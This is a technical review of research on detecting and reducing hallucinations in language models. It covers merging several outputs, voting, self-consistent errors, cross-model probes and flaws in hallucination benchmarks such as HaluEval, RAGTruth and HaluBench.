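*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) uses the wording that a model's answers to one prompt often share. The method samples five outputs and aligns them word by word with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm. Stretches that occur in all five outputs become "consensus nodes" in a graph. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, groups the differing passages between these nodes by meaning. Each group becomes a "disagreement node", weighted by the share of outputs that contain it.

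To write an answer, the method follows the graph from start to finish and keeps the text of every node whose weight reaches a threshold, τ. With five outputs, a node must be shared by at least two to reach a threshold of 0.3, and by at least three to reach 0.5. GPT-4.1 mini then repairs the grammar, or abstains if only fragments remain.

In one example, five biographies of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko all mention his move to Tottenham Hotspur, and three correctly date it to 2008. Four wrongly say he started his career in Spartak Moscow's youth system. Any threshold on these counts that keeps the correct year therefore also keeps the error. The biographies give five different birth dates, all of them wrong, so the method can leave out his date of birth but cannot correct it.

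The grouping step is more lenient than a strict count of claims. Its instructions treat two passages as equivalent if one contains all the information in the other plus more, and the node takes the longest wording. If three outputs mention that a player won the league and a fourth adds "in 2004", the year can enter the answer with the apparent support of all four. This can keep a true detail that only one output contains, but it can also keep a false one.

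Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 people, using Wikipedia to check the claims. With Qwen2.5-72B the averages were:

| Method | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | People answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs, on average | 0.68 | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini asked to write a consensus | 0.69 | 20.9 | 9.0 | 97% |
| Atomic Self-Consistency, minimum of 2 | 0.69 | 18.8 | 6.1 | 97% |
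| Consensus Graphs, τ = 0.3 | 0.72 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| Consensus Graphs, τ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% |

At the lower threshold, the merged biographies contain slightly more supported facts than single outputs and about 30% fewer unsupported ones. The paper's scoring rule gives an abstention a precision of 1, so the precision figures favour methods that abstain more often. But abstention does not explain the whole improvement. Even if every claim about the additional 4% of people for whom the merging method abstains had been false, omitting those claims would have removed only about one unsupported fact per biography, and the actual reduction was 2.4.

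Abstention matters more on questions with false premises, which the model should decline to answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the hallucination score fell from 0.17 for single outputs to 0.07 at a threshold of 0.5. The share of these questions it answered fell from 25% to 11%, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer. Invented answers to an unanswerable question tend to have little in common, so the graph contains only fragments. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote a consensus of the five outputs, the score rose to 0.23.

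### Common and rare subjects need different thresholds

A further experiment with ten outputs for each of 25 people shows what each threshold costs:

| Threshold | Outputs required | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | People answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 13.9 | 4.8 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 11.9 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 76% |

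The first two rows differ only in the claims that appeared in a single output. Raising the minimum from one output to two removed about four supported claims and sixteen unsupported ones per person. So facts like E exist, but in this small sample false claims outnumbered them four to one. A detector that caught 80% of these false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones would leave 3.7 true claims and 3.2 false ones. That is far better than keeping them all, but almost half of the remaining claims would still be false.

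The ratio depends on how much reliable information the model has about the subject. Ghosh and colleagues divided people into five groups by the monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. For the best-known people, the most permissive threshold added many supported facts and hardly any unsupported ones, because the outputs differed mainly in which true facts they mentioned. For obscure people, the outputs differed because they contained guesses, so a strict threshold worked better. A fixed threshold therefore discards too many true claims about famous people or keeps too many false ones about obscure people. Page views can guide the choice of threshold for biographies, but many questions have no equivalent measure.

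### True parts can make a false whole

Counting claims and checking them one at a time both assume that a text made up of true claims is itself true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give a counterexample. A Llama 2 model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure of the same name. The man described never existed, but the biography has a factual precision of 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim for at least one man of that name.

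Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for several people, 4.6 on average, and had five models write biographies from retrieved passages. Four of the models tended to mix up different people. To measure this, they grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, found the real person who best fit the group, and checked the group against that person's page alone. For a biography of John Hemming that combined three men, precision was 71% under this measure, compared with 100% under the usual one. When human annotators applied the new measure to two of the models that mixed people up, the models scored 8% to 16% lower than under the usual measure.

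These were single outputs, but merging several could cause the same error even if each is entirely correct. Suppose three of five outputs describe the swimmer and give his year of birth, while the other two describe the football figure and give his year of death. A rule that keeps any claim found in at least two outputs would keep both years, even though they belong to different people. A safer method would first sort the outputs by the person they describe and merge only within each group. The same problem can arise without shared names, for example when two sales figures are both correct but refer to different years.

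### Steps in a solution

The parts of a reasoned solution depend on one another even more closely. In one correct solution to a word problem, x might be the number of adults, and in another it might be the number of children. The line "x = 12" could be right in the second solution but wrong if copied into the first.

For mathematics, Ghosh and colleagues therefore use the graph to find where the solutions diverge. The model compares the partial solutions at those points, discards those in which it finds an error, and writes a new solution using the rest as drafts. On the MATH problems, Llama-3.3-70B reached 65% accuracy with this method, compared with 59% for a majority vote over the final answers and 61% for assembling shared text. At least one of the five original solutions was correct 70% of the time, so the method still missed some correct answers in the set. With Qwen2.5-72B, the gain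 over a majority vote was only two percentage points. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (2025) likewise describes combining reasoning traces effectively as an unsolved problem.

### Having a model write the merged answer

Many recent systems give all the outputs to a language model and prompt it to write a better answer. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, call their version Fusion-of-N. With five samples from a 111-billion-parameter model, the fused translations into German, Russian and Chinese scored higher than the best individual sample, even when that sample was chosen by comparison with a reference translation, which no method that only selects an output could achieve. The result concerns the quality of translations, not the truth of claims, and the method had less success in mathematics.

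A model that synthesises several outputs can find correct answers that a majority vote misses. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that synthesising several agents' work beat a majority vote on eight of nine datasets. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the synthesised answer differed from the majority answer on 5% to 7% of questions and was right in 82% to 86% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, it was right even though every output was wrong.

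A combined answer is usually no better than the best of its inputs. On one benchmark in *KARL* (2026), an aggregator that combined five outputs produced an answer better than any of them 23.7% of the time. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a synthesised output often just copies one input, and argues that selecting an output can work equally well.

The merging model can also add errors or drop facts. When Ghosh and colleagues compared 25 merged biographies before and after the grammar repair, they found one lost claim and no additions. But GPT-4.1 mini only had to tidy a draft that the graph had already selected. A model that chooses the content itself has many more chances to make mistakes, and GPT-4o-mini's consensus biographies contained more unsupported facts than the single outputs did.

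Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, measured how much content survives such a merge when only one answer contains it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions without search. Grok 4.6 then listed the claims, conflicts, calculations and named sources in the three answers, and in a separate call wrote a final answer from that list. Another model graded every answer against detailed criteria. The final answer met 51.1% of the desirable criteria that exactly one of the three answers had met, compared with 43.7% when a model merged the answers in a single call.

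This loss may help explain why the merged answers were not clearly better than the best single model's. They scored 70.98, which is 0.47 points above Claude Opus 5 (95% interval for the difference, −0.69 to 1.61). They scored 1.87 points above the single-call merge over all 100 questions, but 1.69 points below it on the 68 questions where the recorded model versions matched. It is therefore uncertain whether the separate listing step helps. The experiment also combined answers from different models, which probably draw on more varied knowledge than repeated samples from one model do.

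For some tasks it is better to merge outputs without a model. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 extract relevant items from workplace messages five times. Asking the same model to merge the five results worked no better than keeping every item that appeared in any of them. The test used one model and one person's messages, and keeping every item suits this task unusually well. The messages already exist, so a wrongly selected one is only irrelevant, whereas keeping every claim from ten biographies of a little-known person would mostly add invented claims.

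## Whether agreement between outputs is a sign of truth

Voting, semantic entropy and the merging methods assume that a model's errors vary between samples while true claims recur. The assumption fails when a model has learned something false and repeats it in every answer. How well agreement indicates truth therefore depends on how common such errors are and whether other models make them too.

### Errors that a model repeats

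Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a mistake a self-consistent error. They take a model's greedy answer to a question and sample 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if even one differs. This test is strict, because a wrong answer with a probability of 95% appears in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. The inconsistent group therefore includes some errors that the model makes nearly always.

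Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on trivia and on the science question set SciQ, using nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the larger models' errors. The share also depends on the subject. According to *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, persist when the prompt changes, while errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT are much more random.

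To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built one test set with only inconsistent errors and another with only self-consistent ones, keeping the numbers of right and wrong answers the same. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
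| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The collapse of semantic entropy is partly built into the experiment. The semantic entropy calculation used ten samples, with the same temperature and the same test of equal meaning as the definition of a self-consistent error. Almost every error in the second set should therefore get an entropy of zero, the lowest possible score. If all of them did, the AUROC could not exceed 0.5, whatever the correct answers scored. The measured AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two question sets.

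The other detectors' results are more informative because the definition does not fix their scores in this way. All four scores fall by between 0.13 and 0.19, so repeated errors are also harder to detect from one output. But the probes still do far better than guessing. For this kind of error, extra samples only repeat the printed answer, so a detector that uses one output loses nothing by not having them.

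### A probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues noticed that models often repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore designed a cross-model probe, which runs the finished answer through a second model and applies a separate probe to that model's hidden states. The final score is

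score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe),

where λ is the value between 0 and 1 that works best on held-out data. If the first probe gives an answer 0.30, the second gives it 0.80 and λ is 0.5, the score is 0.55. On Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. It needs only one pass of the second model over the text and no further samples.

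The choice of second model matters. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, its own probe scored 0.825, and four different partners gave these results:

| Second model | Its probe alone | Combined | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With the largest partner, λ is 1, so the first model's hidden states are not used. Much of the gain there comes from the partner's greater knowledge rather than from combining two models. The small partners show that a second model helps a little even without more knowledge. A partner of similar size can help more. Using Qwen2.5-14B as the second model raised the AUROC for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.77 to 0.85.

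### Why more votes may not help

Repeated sampling from one model shows which answer it favours. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. A majority vote over 25 samples will be right about 98% of the time on the first question and 2% on the second. Average accuracy across the two questions stays at 50%, although both votes look more decisive than a single answer.

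Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting improves accuracy where no program can check the answers. The study also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. They asked five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters questions with two possible answers, 100 each about facts, common sense and future events, plus 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Each model answered every question 25 times at temperature 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0.

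Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared five voting rules:

- the majority answer
- the answer with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the model expects its answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the voters predicted

The last rule can select the correct answer even when only an informed minority gives it. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predict that 92% will think so. The correct answer, "no", gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule selects it. This requires some voters who know the truth and expect to be outvoted.

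No rule was consistently better than a single sample, either within one model or when all five models voted. On the factual questions, a majority vote raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% and Qwen3-32B from 74.8% to 77.0%, and barely changed the other three. With only 100 questions, the margins of error are 7 to 10 points, so the experiment could easily miss a modest benefit. On questions about future events, every method scored about 50%, which is unsurprising because the events took place after the models' training data ended.

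The most striking result came from the exam questions, where accuracy was 5.7%, or two right answers out of 35. Coin-flipping would do this badly only about once in 50 million attempts, so bad luck does not explain the result. But the exam's creators rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and a yes-or-no question could pass this filter only if those models all chose the same wrong answer. The subset was therefore selected for shared errors, and perhaps includes some faulty answer keys, so it cannot show how common shared errors are.

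The common-sense results are odd too. For three of the four models tested, the majority answer was correct about 23 or 24 points less often than a single sample. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scored 62.5% on single samples and 38.9% by majority. Both figures can be correct only if, on the questions where the majority was wrong, an average of at least 39% of the samples were right. Votes that close should often change in a new set of samples, yet the winning answer differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in scoring than from harm caused by voting.

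Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also ran a control with no correct answers, in which they showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Models therefore share tendencies as well as knowledge. The cause may be trivial, since a random string often contains one of those four letters, which could push several models towards the same choice. The control does not measure how often models share factual errors.

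### Two figures for shared mistakes

In the same study, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at problems from MATH on which several models were wrong, and found that the models converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. This seems to contradict the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues reported, but the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose model A repeats a mistake on 100 questions, and model B answers the same questions as follows:

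| Model B's answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right | 81 |
| Wrong, but different from A's | 9 |
| The same wrong answer as A's | 10 |

Model B gives the same wrong answer as Model A on 10% of the questions that A gets wrong. Of the 19 questions that both get wrong, they give the same answer to 10, or 53%. The first percentage is lower because its denominator includes questions that B answers correctly. Tan and colleagues use the first measure, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the second.

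The tasks differ as well. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions and counted a mistake as shared only if the second model also made it consistently. In mathematics, a common error such as forgetting a case can lead several models to the same wrong number.

Other studies that count only the questions both models got wrong also find a lot of agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choices would match 33% of the time. On the second, which has more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they had different developers and architectures. A few of these agreements may reflect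 mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark that all 37 models missed. On one of them, every model picked the same wrong option out of nine.

The relevant percentage depends on the use. Someone who wants a second model to expose the first one's errors needs the percentage calculated over all of those errors. In the example, B's answer differs from A's on 90 of the 100 mistakes. When two models agree, the reader needs to know how often agreed answers are wrong, which depends on how hard the questions are. If A and B also agree on 850 correct answers, 10 of their 860 agreed answers are wrong, or about 1%. If they agree on only 60 correct answers, 10 of 70 are wrong, or about 14%.

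Agreement within one model also becomes less reliable on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of this agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content for only 56% of them. In a smaller check, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same 80% level of agreement on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

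### Accuracy matters more than a different developer

A common recommendation is to choose a second model from another company, since its errors should be less correlated with the first one's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much this helps. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these mistakes, the share of false claims that both accept is

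p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 20% and ρ at 0.36, the models share 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% instead, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar result in experiments with 15 models on five datasets, where they used probes to read each model's verdict on a claim. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

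Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. Their method gives each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method misses the error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models' outputs accepted, depending on the dataset. The rest were consistent mistakes, the kind that semantic entropy also misses.

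### What a threshold can do that a forced vote cannot

Although voting failed, methods such as Consensus Graphs removed many unsupported claims from long answers by keeping only what several outputs shared. The main difference is that a method that assembles a biography can leave out a claim that too few outputs support, while a vote on a yes-or-no question has to produce an answer even when the samples split 13 to 12.

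Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe two-option questions as the most favourable setting for voting, but these questions are close to the worst setting for using agreement to detect guesses, because each has only one possible wrong answer. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and guesses five times. With two options, at least three guesses must match, so a rule that requires three matching outputs would never discard the guess. With 20 equally likely options, the same rule would discard it about 98% of the time. Questions about birth dates and book titles are more like the 20-option case.

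Merging outputs can also add true claims that only some of them mention, which is impossible when the outputs are yes-or-no answers. The two sets of results are therefore compatible.

### Combining different models

Other researchers have found benefits from pooling answers across models. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) divided about 40 samples equally among the members of a team, then took a majority vote and calculated semantic entropy over the pool. They compared each team with its best single member, using the same total number of samples. Of 586 teams whose members were strong and similarly capable, 92% had higher accuracy than their best member and 92% had a higher AUROC. The average gains were small, at 1.3% and 1.8% of the best member's score. The 586 teams also overlap heavily, because they were drawn from only 15 models.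 Teams of unequal members gained less reliably, which may help explain the null result of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who gave a 4-billion-parameter model as many votes as one with 235 billion.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) points out that voting, like any method that selects one of the models' answers, cannot be right on a question that every model fails. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The correlation between pairs of models does not determine the share of questions that all models fail. In both cases below, each of three models fails half of the questions, each pair fails together on a quarter of them, and models that fail on the same question give the same wrong answer.

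| Models that fail on each quarter of the questions | Majority vote | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C; A only; B only; C only | 75% | 75% |
| A and B; A and C; B and C; none | 25% | 100% |

A perfect selector always picks a right answer if there is one. Real selectors do much worse. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained programs to pick a model for each question, but they gained almost nothing over always using the best model. A method that writes a new answer is not limited to the perfect selector's score.

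Disagreement between models can also serve purely as a warning. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measured how much one model's answers differ in meaning from those of a group of five models. They compared this with how much ten answers from the one model differ from each other, taking two answers from each of the five to keep the total number of samples equal. The group measure had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70. If the models declined the most uncertain fifth of the HotpotQA questions, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with the group measure and 66.2% without it. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was lower with the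 group measure, at 73.0% compared with 75.0% without it.

Disagreement between models was least useful for news summaries, because many different summaries of an article can be correct. The same problem would affect a list of a drug's side effects. Two models may each list real effects that the other omits, and a detector that treats every difference as a sign of doubt would flag them, even though a merged answer should include them.

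### When to ask a second model

Asking a second model every time takes a lot of computation, so *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) does so only when the first model's answers agree moderately with each other. The method samples ten answers from the first model and calculates how much they disagree on average. It accepts the answer if disagreement is low and flags a hallucination if disagreement is high. In between, it samples ten answers from the second model and decides based on how well the two sets match.

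On three sets of questions, with Llama-3-70B as the second model, cross-checking raised the AUROC by at most 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the set. Getting 95% of that gain still required using the second model on 72% to 87% of the questions. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, but their method accepts high-agreement answers without using the second model to check them, so it misses any self-consistent errors among them.

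Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models separated right answers from wrong ones best when the first model agreed with itself, and that the difference faded as self-agreement fell. Even among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did. Low self-agreement is already a sign that an answer may be wrong, so a second model adds less there. It would make more sense to check the most consistent answers first, at least where a mistake would be serious. On easy questions, however, most answers are highly consistent, so this rule would save little computation.

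## Whether benchmark scores carry over to new data and real use

Researchers usually test a detector on held-out items from the dataset they used to train or tune it, but users need it to work on other questions, other kinds of text and newer models. A high score may not carry over if the detector has learned an accidental feature of the dataset, such as the length of its false answers, or if errors in the labels raised the score.

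### An audit of 22 detectors

Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed their audit, PARALLAX, to find out how much of the reported progress comes from such accidents. They ran 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The datasets were HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA, RAGTruth, HaluBench and a set of questions about legal cases. They used 1,634 items from TruthfulQA and about 500 from each of the others.

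One of the methods is the paper's own probe, DRIFT, which measures how hidden states change between layers. It takes the hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth and averages each layer over the answer's tokens. For each of the six pairs of layers, it subtracts one average from the other and appends two measures of their similarity. Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states have 8,192 numbers, so a logistic regression receives 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 inputs. The subtraction seems unnecessary, because a version that joined the layers instead averaged a higher AUROC over the 12 models, with 0.883 against 0.879 on HaluBench and 0.718 against 0.669 on TruthfulQA.

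The table gives AUROC with Llama-3.3-70B for some of the methods:

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
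| Variance of hidden states, ten samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The text-similarity baseline compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer, without using anything from the model, and reaches 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu therefore conclude that DRIFT's score of 0.96 on the same dataset is not evidence of a signal in the hidden states. They blame the datasets and argue that four of them include the correct answer in the prompt.

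### Where the answer in the prompt comes from

For HaluEval, at least, the flaw comes from the PARALLAX audit's formatting rather than from the dataset. HaluEval's own test gives the model one answer, either the correct one or the false one. A diagram in PARALLAX instead shows the prompt followed by both answers, labelled "Correct" and "Hallucination". HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA do store a true and a false answer to each question, but researchers don't have to show both at once. The flaw does not invalidate scores that other researchers obtained by showing one answer at a time.

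HaluEval's format inflates scores. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran DRIFT on newly generated answers to HaluEval's questions, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The text-similarity baseline is harder to interpret. Its published formula gives one number for each pair of answers, which does not explain how it ranks the false answer above the true one. It also needs the reference answer, which no detector has in real use. A fairer control would be a simple text classifier given the same single answer as the detector.

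The main evidence that probes work comes from HaluBench, which is less clean than assumed in the audit. It mixes items from older datasets, including HaluEval, and GPT-4o produced many of its false answers by altering correct ones. The best single method reached its full HaluBench score with only 20 training examples. A probe that needs so few examples is probably detecting something simpler than whether answers are true across medicine, finance and general knowledge. It may be detecting the style of GPT-4o's alterations or which dataset an item came from.

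The PARALLAX audit's figures also vary between tables. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results, 0.89 in a table of checks and 0.40 in a table about transfer between datasets. Small differences between methods in PARALLAX are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Why the probes failed on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark and report that every method scored an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their results table also lists scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe that measures how hidden states vary over ten completions, so the one clear success relied on comparing several outputs. With 500 items and RAGTruth's mix of labels, a useless detector's AUROC would vary by only about 0.055 either way, so 0.78 is far outside the margin of error. However, the same probe scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, where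 models repeat popular myths with little variation, and the 0.78 is a single unexplained result that needs repeating.

The other methods that compare samples may have been tested unfairly. According to an appendix, all generation used greedy decoding, which would make ten samples nearly identical, although they must have varied somewhat for the variance probe to have anything to measure. SelfCheckGPT also needs further samples from the model that wrote the answer being checked, and Llama-3.3-70B did not write RAGTruth's answers.

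Detectors that compare the answer with its source do much better on RAGTruth. In Yamada and Arase's tests, LettuceDetect marked hallucinated text in the dataset's answers to questions with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.62. These figures can't be compared directly with AUROC scores, but random guessing would give a precision equal to the share of the text that is hallucinated, which is small.

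The difference comes mostly from the training. RAGTruth's training set has about 15,000 answers with the hallucinated words marked, and training a detector such as LettuceDetect adjusts all its weights so that it learns how an answer should relate to its source. The probes in PARALLAX were trained on about 400 answers with one label each, and training them did not change the model that supplied the hidden states. DRIFT also averages over the whole answer, so three false tokens out of 150 make up 2% of the average.

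Hidden states carry some information about hallucinations in RAGTruth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained logistic regressions on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for the model's own RAGTruth answers. These probes scored 0.64 to 0.69 on each of the dataset's three tasks, which is modest but better than guessing. The same experiments showed that much higher published scores on RAGTruth rely on a shortcut.

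### Recognising the task instead of the error

The shortcut concerns ReDeEP, a detector that won attention for its results on RAGTruth. ReDeEP estimates how much a model's attention draws on the supplied text and how much its later processing adds from what it learned in training. Little of the first and much of the second count as signs of hallucination. Dubanowska and colleagues split its score by task. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-2-7B's answers:

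| Task | Answers with an error | ReDeEP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a business from its records | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summarising news | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The combined score is higher than any of its parts because AUROC pairs each hallucinated answer with every correct one in the dataset, and many of these pairs come from different tasks. Since 86% of the business descriptions contain an error, a detector can rank many of the pairs correctly just by scoring business descriptions above all other answers. Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It scored 0.71, about as well as SAPLMA (0.70) and an entropy probe (0.71). The task is easy to recognise because the business records are in JSON, a structured data format. A logistic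 regression on the hidden states identified it perfectly.

Five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth, including ReDeEP, SAPLMA and the logistic regression, scored between 0.48 and 0.55 when tested on Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD questions. Scores for transfer between RAGTruth tasks ranged from 0.45 to 0.65, and most were close to 0.50. Methods without a trained classifier also transferred poorly. On Llama-3-8B's answers in Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth, though both datasets contain answers written from supplied text.

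Some of these failures may be less complete than they look. For the logistic regressions and random forests, the reported AUROC nearly always equals the average recall over the two classes. Computing AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores gives this result. If a new dataset raises all the scores, the old threshold flags almost everything and an AUROC computed this way drops towards 0.5, even if the ranking is still good. Choosing a new threshold could fix that. However, SAPLMA's results do not show this pattern, and it scored only 0.55 on SQuAD.

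PARALLAX reports similar results for DRIFT. After training on HaluBench, DRIFT scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets. It scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but HaluBench contains HaluEval items, so this was hardly a test on new data.

However, Azaria and Mitchell's probe did well on topics left out of its training, and the entity probes of Obeso and colleagues did well on medical and mathematical prompts. Azaria and Mitchell's test changed only the topic and kept the same form of sentence. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on text covering many subjects, with labels on individual names, dates and citations, so the probes could not rely on how often a type of task produces errors instead of detecting the errors themselves. Probes seem to carry over to new subjects better than to new tasks, and precise labels probably help.

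Detectors that don't rely on hidden states can also do worse on new data. The mmBERT detector, which compares an answer with a source passage, did much worse on FAVA's test set than on PsiloQA's, and TokenHD did worse on mathematical solutions written by a different model.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend several checks for new detectors. A detector should outperform both a crude rule based on features of the dataset and a simple linear probe. Its designers should tune it on one dataset, test it on another, and check whether it handles logical changes such as negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that SAPLMA's accuracy could fall to chance on negated sentences. Finally, a detector should mark the false part of an answer, which is hard for one that only recognises the task.

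Another weakness of RAGTruth is that it contains only one answer from each model to each prompt, generated with some randomness. Dubanowska and colleagues point out that an error in the recorded answer might not appear in most other samples from the same model. A detector that responds to the difficulty of the prompt would then be wrong about the recorded answer but right about the model's usual behaviour, or the reverse.

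### Labels that mistake long answers for false ones

Label errors can also produce scores that do not carry over. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the common practice of labelling an answer by its word overlap with a reference. The rule under study counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.3. Suppose the reference is the single word "Warsaw" and the answer contains that word among N words. Recall is 1, precision is 1/N, and the score is

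2 × (1/N) × 1 / (1/N + 1) = 2/(N + 1).

This falls below 0.3 once N reaches 6. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" has six words and scores 0.29, so the rule labels it a hallucination.

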